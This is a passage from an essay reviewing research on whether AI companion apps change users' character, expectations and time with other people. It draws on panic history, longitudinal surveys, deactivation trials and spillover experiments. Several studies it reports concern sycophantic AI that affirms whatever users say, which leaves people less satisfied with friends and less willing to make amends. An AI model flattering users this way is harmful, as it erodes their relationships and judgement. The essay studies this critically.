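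Such tendencies are fairly stable too. In 2000, Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 152 longitudinal studies to measure how well people kept their rank on a trait over roughly seven years. The correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at thirty and about 0.74 between fifty and seventy. If middle-aged people largely keep their rank through new jobs, marriages and bereavements, an app's affection score seems unlikely to change it.

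Both positions suggest that a companion is unlikely to change anyone's character. Situationists think there is little general character to change, while trait psychologists think there is plenty but that everything else in a person's life holds it in place. The two positions can't both be entirely right, so their reasons for doubt can't be combined into a stronger case. Still, someone who can't decide between them has reason to doubt whichever is right.

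Both arguments also have gaps. A companion that is always available becomes part of the user's situation, so a situationist should expect someone who consults Ani during a quarrel with their sister to behave differently in that quarrel. Stable rankings don't rule out a general shift, because if every user became less patient by the same amount, neither their order nor the correlation would change. The low figure for childhood also suggests that doubts based on stability apply least to the young.

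### Earlier alarms about new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening and viewing to an alcoholic's drinking. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this case to argue that societies repeat the same panic over new technologies. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians hand the problem to scientists. The scientists lack a theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start from scratch. Before they have an answer, people begin worrying about a newer technology.

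According to Orben, early research in each cycle tends to be weak in the same way. Researchers treat the technology as a single thing and its audience as all alike, and they look for a link with whatever people fear at the time. They don't ask which uses affect which people until later. A study of whether "AI" makes "young people" less empathetic would fit this pattern, since it would lump Ani's meter together with homework help.

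The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of research on violent video games, co-wrote Behavioral Scientist's *A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology*, which describes how hard such questions are to settle. In 1969 the US Surgeon General's Office commissioned 23 studies on television violence, costing a million dollars. The results suggested that television might make some children more aggressive in some circumstances. The New York Times reported that TV violence was harmless to the young, but psychologists wrote in to say the studies had found a causal link.

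Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* applies this history to companions. It discusses Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and whose mother sued the company. The essay compares the case with failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on rock songs, and criticises California's companion bill for relying on two studies that had not been peer reviewed. It also acknowledges that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, and asks researchers to decide in advance what evidence would convince them. US states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, similarly urges lawmakers to avoid a moral panic.

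Other researchers repeat the warning about methods without concluding that the fears are baseless. *From social media to artificial intelligence*, a commentary in a Lancet journal, urges those who study AI and young people to correct the faults that led to misunderstandings about social media. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that anyone measuring the harm from adopting sycophantic AI must compare it with whatever it replaces, which for most people is probably not an AI that condemns them. This comparison is right for deciding whether companions do more harm than good, but it can't isolate the effect of their rewards.

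Even an unbroken record of false alarms about new media would leave a real chance that the next alarm is justified. Suppose novels, radio, comics, television, video games and social media all caused alarm and all proved harmless. For someone who starts with no opinion and treats each medium as a draw from the same pool, a simple rule puts that chance at 1/(6 + 2), or about 12%. If one of the six alarms was justified, the figure doubles to 25%. After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* argues that social media was such a case, and that parents didn't act in time because they didn't recognise the harm as it happened.

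The record of past alarms is also less clear than this calculation assumes. By Orben's own account, people usually drop an alarm because a newer technology distracts them, so the fact that they dropped it doesn't show it was wrong. Some new media also cause no panic. Heisel (2026), in *Americans Didn't Panic About the Telephone. We Didn't Need To*, reviewed more than 40,000 articles from the telephone's first thirty years and found no evidence of one. Other alarms are right, as the one about smoking was, and the Surgeon General's television project took its design from the committee that had examined the dangers of smoking.

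Orben expects harmful technologies to come eventually, if they haven't already, and doesn't use the cycle to dismiss new fears. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) includes AI among the technologies whose harms scientists are still debating. Radio is a loose comparison for contingent rewards, because a crime drama sounded the same whatever the child did. Video games are a much closer precedent for Ani's meter, which scored every message, because they also reward particular conduct.

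## The view that companions change expectations and time, not character

A companion could harm someone's relationships without changing their manners. Suppose a user talks with Ani every evening and is as patient with their sister as ever. But they may ring her once a week instead of three times, and feel after each call that she was slow to understand. On the third view, companions affect people mainly in this way.

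Researchers call it displacement when time or attention that would have gone to other people goes to an AI system instead. The idea is older than chatbots. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people who had recently gone online talked less with their families and became lonelier the more they used the internet. When they followed many of the same people for longer, most of the harm disappeared. Kraut also co-authored two of the recent studies of AI.

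This view assumes less than the habit argument, because the user doesn't have to practise any particular behaviour with Ani or carry it over to the sister. A companion can take up time the user would have spent with other people without rewarding the user at all. Changes in expectations depend more on rewards, because a user who gets used to a companion that always agrees may find people who sometimes disagree harder to deal with.

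### Agreement and the effort of being understood

The best evidence on expectations comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. The studies compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed the user's views, with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives and took no side. Both used the same OpenAI model, with identical instructions on tone and format. Because such models tend to flatter people by default, the researchers ran each neutral answer through the model a second time to remove any leftover validation.

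The comparison therefore isolates the effect of agreement, one of the less obvious rewards companions give. But the sycophantic AI affirmed whatever people said, so unlike Ani's meter, it didn't reward one kind of behaviour over another.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want four kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs and rated the support they got.

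| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI (d) | Rated higher from sycophantic than from neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

People mainly wanted understanding and validation from those close to them, which is what the sycophantic AI provided best. It was no more informative than the neutral AI.

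The third study tested whether this affects what people expect from those they confide in. Each of 592 participants named someone they would normally go to for advice about a problem, discussed the problem with an AI, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a partner. But participants made these predictions minutes after a single chat, and the study didn't track whether the real conversations happened or how they went.

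### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. People in the AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. The AI kept no memory between conversations, whereas most commercial companions keep some.

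One of the four primary outcomes the researchers had named in advance differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Both groups still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI (d = 0.19). The researchers detected no difference in how well people felt others understood them, in how favourably they rated themselves against the average person, or in intellectual humility (the readiness to accept that one may be wrong). If three weeks of agreement had made people noticeably more arrogant, the groups should have differed on the last two measures.

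The result that best fits this view is that users of the sycophantic AI reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral AI (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). The researchers detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people (d = −0.03). They concluded that the AI's agreement had changed how people perceived their social lives, but not how they behaved.

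Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The researchers had said in advance that they would look at it, but it wasn't one of the study's four main outcomes. The finding is therefore more trustworthy than one picked out afterwards but less trustworthy than a successful prediction, so another team needs to repeat it.

It is also unclear which AI caused the difference. The sycophantic AI may have made people less content with their friends, which would be a harm. But the difference would also appear, without any harm, if three weeks of balanced advice made people more content with their friends and the sycophantic AI had no effect. The group without AI could have helped settle this, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the main results don't compare their satisfaction with anyone else's. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare AI users' emotional well-being with that of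 the no-AI group, and found signs of a small benefit from using AI of any kind.

The researchers' explanation is that the AI raised the standard by which people judged others. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This is suggestive, but the study randomly assigned only which AI people used, not how understood they felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and their satisfaction.

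A rival explanation is that people came away thinking worse of the friends and relatives they had complained about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with another 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. One conversation may still affect what people do next, since *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict.

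Two further results suggest that the effect is not limited to a few isolated people. The effects were not concentrated among participants with weaker social ties. And when 500 people in the fifth study tried all three AIs without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. If people choose their companions the same way, many will end up with the kind that may make their friends seem less satisfying.

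### Time with people on Character.AI

Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that participants spent less time with other people, but the twelve scheduled conversations left them plenty of time for friends. People who use companions by choice can spend hours a day on them. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later.

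The researchers measured how central chatbots were to people's daily lives, how much people used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. People who scored higher on any of these measures at the second survey spent less time with others in person. A user one standard deviation above average on the first measure spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. A correlation of that size would account for about 3% of the variation in time with people. Those who spent less time with people also reported lower well-being.

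The two surveys, a year apart, are weak evidence of what caused what, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people in person only in the second. If they had asked in both, they could have checked whether heavy users saw less of other people over the year. Companions may have taken up time that users would have spent with friends, or people with few friends may have turned to companions. Moving to a new town could also lead someone to use a companion more and see friends less.

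One of the team's own checks adds to the doubt. The link between chatbot use and well-being weakened when the researchers gave more weight to use a year earlier and less to current use. This fits with people using chatbots more during difficult periods, but also with chatbots causing harm that fades once people cut back.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because the researchers could no longer reach them. Zhang and colleagues had recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 60% of the original group were no longer active there. By that count, more than nine in ten of those still active came back.

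But heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. Each additional standard deviation of use at the start reduced the odds of returning by about 37%. If heavy users with busy social lives tended to leave Prolific while those who were often at home stayed, the second survey would show a link between heavy use and isolation even if there had been none among the original 1,182 people.

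Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with the Heckman correction, which used what they knew about each person at the start to estimate that person's chance of returning, then adjusted the later results accordingly. The method works best with a factor that affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Here the strongest predictor of returning was how many Prolific tasks a person had already completed. Someone who does a lot of paid surveys may well spend more time at home, so that number is probably related to time with people. The correction is better than none, but it can't recover the answers that the 743 people who didn't return would have given.

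Interviews give some reason to think that companions mostly fill time that people would have spent alone. *All the Lonely People* (Data & Society, 2025) reports that many users, when asked when in the day they turned to chatbots, answered "When I'm alone". They described late nights, insomnia and gaps after work meetings. Talking to Ani at three in the morning does not take the place of a phone call. But some interviewees used chatbots as a refuge from other people's expectations, and for them being alone may have been partly a choice that the chatbot made easier.

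People were already talking less before companions became popular. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer, who used audio recordings from 22 studies to estimate how much people speak. Between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, or 28% in total. If a user now talks to their sister less than they did in 2019, companions may have contributed, but so may whatever was already reducing conversation.

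### Two weeks without AI

An experiment can test whether AI use affects people's social lives, rather than the reverse, by changing how much they use it. Earlier trials mostly gave people a chatbot. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did not find that the type of chatbot or conversation affected how much people socialised. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

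Loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. That group also reported more frequent in-person contact and more social support. The differences between the groups in daily social interactions and time spent socialising widened during the fortnight, though the difference in time spent socialising over the whole period could have been due to chance. Both groups worked for about the same amount of time, and Zhao and colleagues found no reliable change in the fourteen-day group's mood or general well-being.

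Some participants' comments suggest how this happened. In about 8% of their written answers, people mentioned turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Many people keep in touch through small exchanges like these. About 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all, and almost as many reported an improvement.

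People who used AI for the most hours a day did not benefit most from giving it up. This does not fit well with the simplest account of displacement, in which AI makes people lonelier by taking up their time. The benefit was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of what they do. Long-standing users may also have got out of the habit of asking other people for help, which would be a modest change in conduct.

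Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, those who had gone without it for a fortnight were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The break may have had lasting benefits, or they may have been less lonely because they were still using AI less. They reported using it less than the other group did, although the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference.

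There are other reasons for caution. About 86% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn an $80 bonus for keeping to the rules, completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who could earn $5.71. Correcting for the uneven dropout gave similar results. But everyone knew whether they had given up AI, and people who have just made an effort for two weeks may be inclined to say it did them good. Zhao and colleagues had also chosen their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found during the fortnight.

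The study's main limitation is that it did not test companions. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who gave up Ani for a fortnight might gain more, because they could spend those evenings with other people, but they might also be lonelier, because they would lose something they treat as company.

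### Feeling isolated and being disconnected

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed people who chose to use chatbots socially. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

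Because Folk and Dunn asked the same questions each time, they could look at which change came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. So both explanations of the Character.AI result may be right, and loneliness and chatbot use could keep increasing each other. Folk and Dunn also checked whether events such as a breakup or a house move might explain the pattern, but people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more.

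A broader measure of how socially connected people felt gave a different result. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not reliably predict feeling less connected. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, and that "we wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image." This is close to the view that companions affect how people feel about their social lives without changing their character.

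The contrast could result from how the study was done. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, and answers to one question vary more by chance between surveys than a score based on several. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. They also did not assign anyone to use chatbots, so problems in people's lives that the surveys missed could have increased both chatbot use and isolation.

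Dunn has also helped run experiments with mixed results. In one, students talked with a supportive chatbot, talked with a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked with a student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. Users may therefore be worse off if a companion replaces conversation with even a stranger. In another experiment, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who had chatted with AI about something irrelevant. Time spent with AI can therefore lead to time with people, at least when that is the user's aim.

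### Would changed expectations be a change of disposition?

Further studies may confirm that agreeable companions leave people less satisfied with their friends and relatives, and that the dissatisfaction lasts after users delete the app. It isn't obvious whether that would count against the claim that companions don't change character.

On one view, a change in what users expect of other people is not a change in their character. Expectations are beliefs about what will happen, and people revise them when they turn out to be wrong. A user who expects a call with their sister to be hard work, and finds that it isn't, will expect less trouble next time. Until then, the belief need not affect how they treat her, since a person can find someone slow to understand and still explain things patiently. Similarly, a traveller who returns from a fortnight in a good hotel may find their own bed hard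 for a few nights, but nobody would say they had become fussy. The three-week study fits this view quite well, because the sycophantic AI's users were less satisfied but no less humble, and saw as much of other people as the neutral AI's users did.

The other answer is that a disposition includes how a person tends to feel and judge, as well as how they act. If a user comes away disappointed from conversations with their sister, their flatmate and their colleagues because none of them sees the point at once, they have become harder to please across many situations. Good manners might hide this, but Aristotle would still have counted it as part of their character, since he thought virtue meant feeling rightly as well as acting rightly. People don't usually hide disappointment for long, and over a few years the user may start to interrupt these people or stop ringing them.

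Part of the disagreement comes from the word "expect", which can express either a prediction or a demand. Someone who expects a train to be late is making a prediction, and will revise it if the train is on time. Someone who expects their friends to be on time is setting a standard, which a late friend doesn't disprove. If users only made mistaken predictions about how well people listen, ordinary life could correct them. But if they demanded better listening from everyone, and still did so after leaving the app, that would be a change of disposition on any reasonable definition.

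Ibrahim and colleagues' third study measured predictions, since participants estimated how much effort a conversation would take. Their satisfaction result is harder to classify. Users of the sycophantic AI felt about as well understood by other people as users of the neutral AI did, but were less satisfied with their social lives, which may mean they held other people to a higher standard. However, participants were still using the AI when they gave their ratings, so even a real difference might have disappeared within days of the last conversation. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute are studying whether prolonged use of language models changes what people expect of others, and whether any such change affects how much they help or harm others.

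Time lost to a companion could also eventually change character. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that if people talk to each other less often or less deeply, they may get worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Shannon Vallor raises much the same worry about moral skills that people no longer practise. A user who had grown impatient after years of seeing few people would have changed in disposition, even if Ani had never given them any points. The points and praise would have contributed only to the extent that they kept the user in the app.

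## Whether conduct with an AI carries over to people

The habit view and the view that people keep AI and human company apart differ first on spillover. If Ani's points lead a user to ask more patient questions in the app, the habit view predicts that the user will also ask their sister more of them, while the other view predicts that they mostly won't. The view that companions change what users expect and how they spend their time is compatible with either result.

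Researchers have begun to test this by having people interact with an AI and then measuring how they treat or judge a person. These interactions usually lasted minutes, and none of the experiments below used a commercial companion app.

### A short chat and a harsher verdict

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, asked 1,261 people to work with a partner on a funny caption for a photograph. They told a random subset that the partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant called Alex. Everyone actually chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions when it played Alex. After two and a half minutes, participants rated a caption supposedly written by someone called Taylor ("Im bearly full!") on a scale from 1 to 10.

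People who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower (d = 0.24). In a second experiment, the difference was 0.24 when Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when only the researchers would see it.

The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. The AI group had not become used to better captions, since 946 other people found the two groups' captions equally funny. The AI group was also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

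An exploratory analysis of the chat transcripts suggests that people were more demanding with the AI than with "Alex", treated it more as a tool and showed less positive feeling. This fits norm leakage only in part, because they were no less polite to the AI.

Because everyone in the experiment had a partner, the experiment can't show whether the AI made people harsher or Alex made them more generous. The difference matters for companions because, if a few minutes with a friendly stranger puts people in a kind mood, someone who chats with Ani instead of sitting alone might judge others no differently.

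Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, varied how people spoke to the AI. Participants, all of whom supervised others at work, used ChatGPT for two tasks, with instructions to praise it, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral. They then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten to test a product. (To catch anyone who let a chatbot write the email, the researchers hid a request for the word "oblivious" in white text, and threw out the nineteen replies that contained it.)

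Participants who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21. This is a large difference (d of about 0.8), but it comes from 151 emails spread over four groups, and Bernays and colleagues report no difference between either of these groups and the neutral one. Participants who had just followed an instruction to be harsh may also have guessed what sort of email the researchers expected.

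A side result of the same experiment was that ChatGPT improved its answers more when people praised it or got angry than when they stayed neutral. If better answers are a reward, users could learn from them to be kind or to lose their temper.

### Cooperating with bots, then with people

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play ten rounds with a partner they believed to be a bot or a person, and then ten rounds with a new partner who really was a person.

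The first partner was always a simple program. It cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous move. Tit for tat is close to a contingent reward, because after the first round the participant gets the partner's cooperation only by cooperating. A program that always cooperates gives the same benefit whatever the participant does, rather like Ani, which is instructed to be "crazy in love" from the start.

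The table gives odds ratios for cooperating with the new, human partner. A ratio above 1 means more cooperation than in the comparison group.

| The first partner | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Played tit for tat, compared with choosing at random | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperated, compared with choosing at random | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Was a bot, compared with a supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |

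For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.93 raises that to about 74%, and an odds ratio of 0.74 lowers it to about 53%.

The second experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, the two people in each new pair came from the same condition, so two people who had just been in the tit-for-tat condition could keep each other cooperating. People who had played a bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. In the second, Harrell and Traeger paired people without regard to condition, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

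The good effects then faded quickly. The extra cooperation disappeared by the fifth round with the new partner after tit for tat, and by the third after a program that always cooperated. Discrimination learning predicts roughly this pattern, as people learn that the new partner has their own way of playing. By contrast, people whose first partner had always defected began the second game much like the random group, but by the fourth round they were cooperating less, and continued to.

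Conduct that a bot had rewarded carried over to a person, at least for a few rounds. It is less clear that the reward had to depend on conduct, because Harrell and Traeger compared tit for tat with random play, not with constant cooperation. In the second experiment, the margins of error for tit for tat and random play also overlap widely. The carry-over was about as strong from supposed humans as from bots, which suggests that people respond to how their last partner treated them, whether that partner was a human or a bot.

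The lower cooperation after playing a bot is a separate effect that appeared regardless of how the bot behaved. In the second experiment, people reported less empathy for a bot than for a person before the first round, and this partly accounted for their lower cooperation with the human later. Rewards could not have caused this gap in empathy because the bot had not yet done anything. The effect may be weaker for AI companions. Participants saw a picture of a robot and exchanged no words with it, whereas someone who spends every evening with Ani may feel plenty of empathy for the character.

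### Punishing someone else's unfairness

Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024), in *AI-induced indifference*, studied what people do after an AI treats them unfairly. In four experiments with a total of 2,425 participants, either an AI or a person gave each participant a bad deal in dividing money or tasks. In a second game, participants could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, a human who had been unfair.

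People who had got a bad deal from an AI later punished unfairness less often than people who had got the same deal from a person. The rates were 12% and 19% in the first experiment. In the next two, which added a fair player to the second game, they were 78% and 88%, then 74% and 84%. The last experiment used real stakes and divided time instead of money in its first game, and the rates were 64% and 77%. One of the middle experiments took place a year before ChatGPT's release and the other a year after, so familiarity with chatbots seems to have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same bad deal, and that this weakened their wish to punish unfairness afterwards.

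As Harrell and Traeger point out, nobody in these experiments met a fair AI, so the results can't separate the effect of unfair AI from the effect of AI in general. The AI may also have had no effect, and being cheated by a person may instead make people angrier and therefore keener to punish the next cheat they meet. Researchers count costly punishment as prosocial because it upholds fairness, but a user who lets an unfair stranger off might seem forgiving to people who know them.

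### An effect in women only

In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (2025), Pisch, Undorf and colleagues had 158 people solve a difficult language task with either a human or an AI assistant, then play dictator games, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. Working with the AI made only the participants who identified as female less prosocial. The researchers suggest that these women came to trust the assistant's good intentions less.

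Findings that hold in only one subgroup often fail to replicate. If half of the 158 participants were women, about 40 women worked with the AI and 40 with a human. In groups that small, chance can easily move d by 0.4 in either direction. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 in both sexes, but the study finds 0.5 in women and 0.3 in men. Only the women's result would be statistically significant, so it would look as if only women were affected. But even if the sexes didn't differ, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.2 about half the time. To show that the sexes differ, researchers have to test the difference between them, which takes a much larger sample.

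Researchers can also divide participants by age, education or experience with AI, and each division adds another chance of a fluke. Harrell and Traeger had 26 times as many participants and found that playing a bot affected both men and women. This makes the restriction to women look more like chance, but it doesn't refute the result, because their bots were much simpler and the game was different.

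### Robots that seem to have feelings

Just watching an AI may affect how people see others. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind and then showed slightly more support for treating workers badly, for example by replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 against 2.64 out of 7, d = 0.38).

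In another of their studies, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or poor at understanding emotion. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which gift card they would like if they won a draw. Among those who had read the article describing AI as good at understanding emotion, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of the others.

Kim and McGill's explanation is that seeing machines as more human makes people seem a little more like machines. In the gift-card study, readers of the more flattering article placed a typical person lower on a scale from mindless object to fully developed human (78 against 83 out of 100). This could matter for companions, which companies promote largely on their emotional skill. But the effect seems fragile. It reversed when the researchers added a paragraph saying that Atlas had X-ray and thermal vision.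 People who had watched the dance then saw others as more human than people who had watched the parkour did. It would be surprising if the effect of months of talking with Ani depended on such a small cue.

### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing approval as a reward, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns of live chat.

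People whose side the AI took were less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes, and 10% lower, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the one with real disputes. They also felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. Both effects were smallest in the real disputes, the most lifelike experiment. Cheng and colleagues also found that 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person after a sycophantic reply from the AI, compared with 75% after a critical one.

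A warm, chatty style made no difference to people's willingness to make amends, so the effect came from the agreement rather than the friendliness. It also made no difference whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or a human, although they trusted the supposed AI less. In the experiments by Tey and colleagues and by Harrell and Traeger, by contrast, believing that the partner was an AI was enough to change how people behaved afterwards. There are probably at least two kinds of spillover, one from what an AI tells people and one from how they regard it.

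The main weakness is that the sycophantic AI was compared with one that disapproved, so agreement may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a truly neutral comparison hard to construct. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI, they found no effect on how much people blamed the other person. The two teams measured different things, but this result suggests that criticism caused some of the difference in willingness to apologise.

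It is also doubtful that the approval worked as reinforcement. People clearly like approval. "It makes us feel good", the psychologist Anat Perry told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Participants were 13% more inclined to return to the AI that had agreed with them, so the behaviour that the approval most plainly encouraged was consulting the AI. A simpler explanation for the reluctance to apologise is that people who hear they were right see less to apologise for. A friend who misjudged the quarrel would have the same effect. To test reinforcement, researchers would need an AI that approved of some conduct and not of other conduct, over many conversations, and they would need to find out what people went on to do. Cheng and colleagues instead asked about intentions straight after the exchange.

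In July 2026, Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions another of the study's findings, that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human judgements came from sources such as online comments, and people flatter each other in ordinary life too. Meng writes that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

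Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral judge, and paid online raters gave similar results. They left open whether close friends would be more or less critical. The experiments don't depend on how critical friends would be, since they compared one reply with another. The question matters more for companions, because hearing support from Ani changes little if a user's sister would have taken their side anyway.

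### The word "bungo"

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, taught 22 children aged five to ten a speech habit they can't have picked up elsewhere. An animated character on a tablet, secretly controlled by a researcher, told each child that it sometimes began to talk very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. It then slowed down. Fourteen children used the word straight away, and the other eight did so after a few reminders. The faster speech was a small contingent reward, because the character sped up only when the child said the word.

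The children then talked in turn with a second character, a parent, and a researcher they didn't know, each of whom began to speak more slowly. Parents slowed their speech again at home within about a day.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second animated character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
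| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Children said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the characters. Of the thirteen who used it with their parents, eleven turned it into a game. One girl, beaming, told her mother "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it, and several parents described it as a private joke. Most children sat politely through the researcher's slow questions, though some smirked or caught their parent's eye. Only two of those who had just said "bungo" to a parent said it to the researcher.

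Neither the habit view nor its opposite predicts this very well. The word quickly carried over to people. But slow speech was the cue in every conversation, so if the cue alone had triggered the word, the researcher should have heard it about as often as the parents did. The children seem to have considered who they were talking to. An adult who did the same might use one of Ani's pet phrases as a joke with their sister but not in a budget meeting.

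The study was small and had no control group. With 22 children, a rate of 18% is compatible with a true figure from about 5% to 40%. The researcher always came after the parent, when the novelty may have worn off, and slowed down for only three questions. Parents were also supposed to speed up when they heard the word, so its use at home doesn't show that children would have kept saying it without a reward. And a child risks nothing by saying "bungo" to a parent, whereas an adult who treats a sister with contempt will soon face consequences.

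### Why habit is an unlikely explanation

These experiments suggest that people don't keep their dealings with AI strictly separate from their dealings with other people. In several tasks, what people did with an AI, heard from it or believed about it affected how they judged or treated someone else a few minutes later. The effects were mostly small, and the longest delay before measuring one was about a day, in the parents' test at home.

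These results support the habit view less than they seem to. Lally's volunteers took weeks to form even simple daily habits, so a two-and-a-half-minute chat about captions is too short to form one. Mood, irritation or a recent example of how others behave could produce most of these results, and all of these influences can pass within hours. If habit were responsible, people with more practice at talking to AI should show a larger effect. Tey and colleagues tested this among participants who had all used conversational AI more than once or twice, and found that experience made no difference.

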